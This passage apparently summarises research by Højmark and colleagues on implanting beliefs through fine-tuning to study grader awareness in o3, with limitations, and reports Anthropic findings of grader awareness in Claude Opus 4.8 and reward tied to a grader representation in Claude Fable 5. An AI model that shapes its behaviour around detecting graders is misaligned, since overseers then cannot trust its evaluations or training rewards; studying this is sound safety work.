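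The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable effects, so if the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may be the reason. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and future models may notice that these beliefs were implanted.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so its reward depended partly on that representation and not only on its skill at the task.
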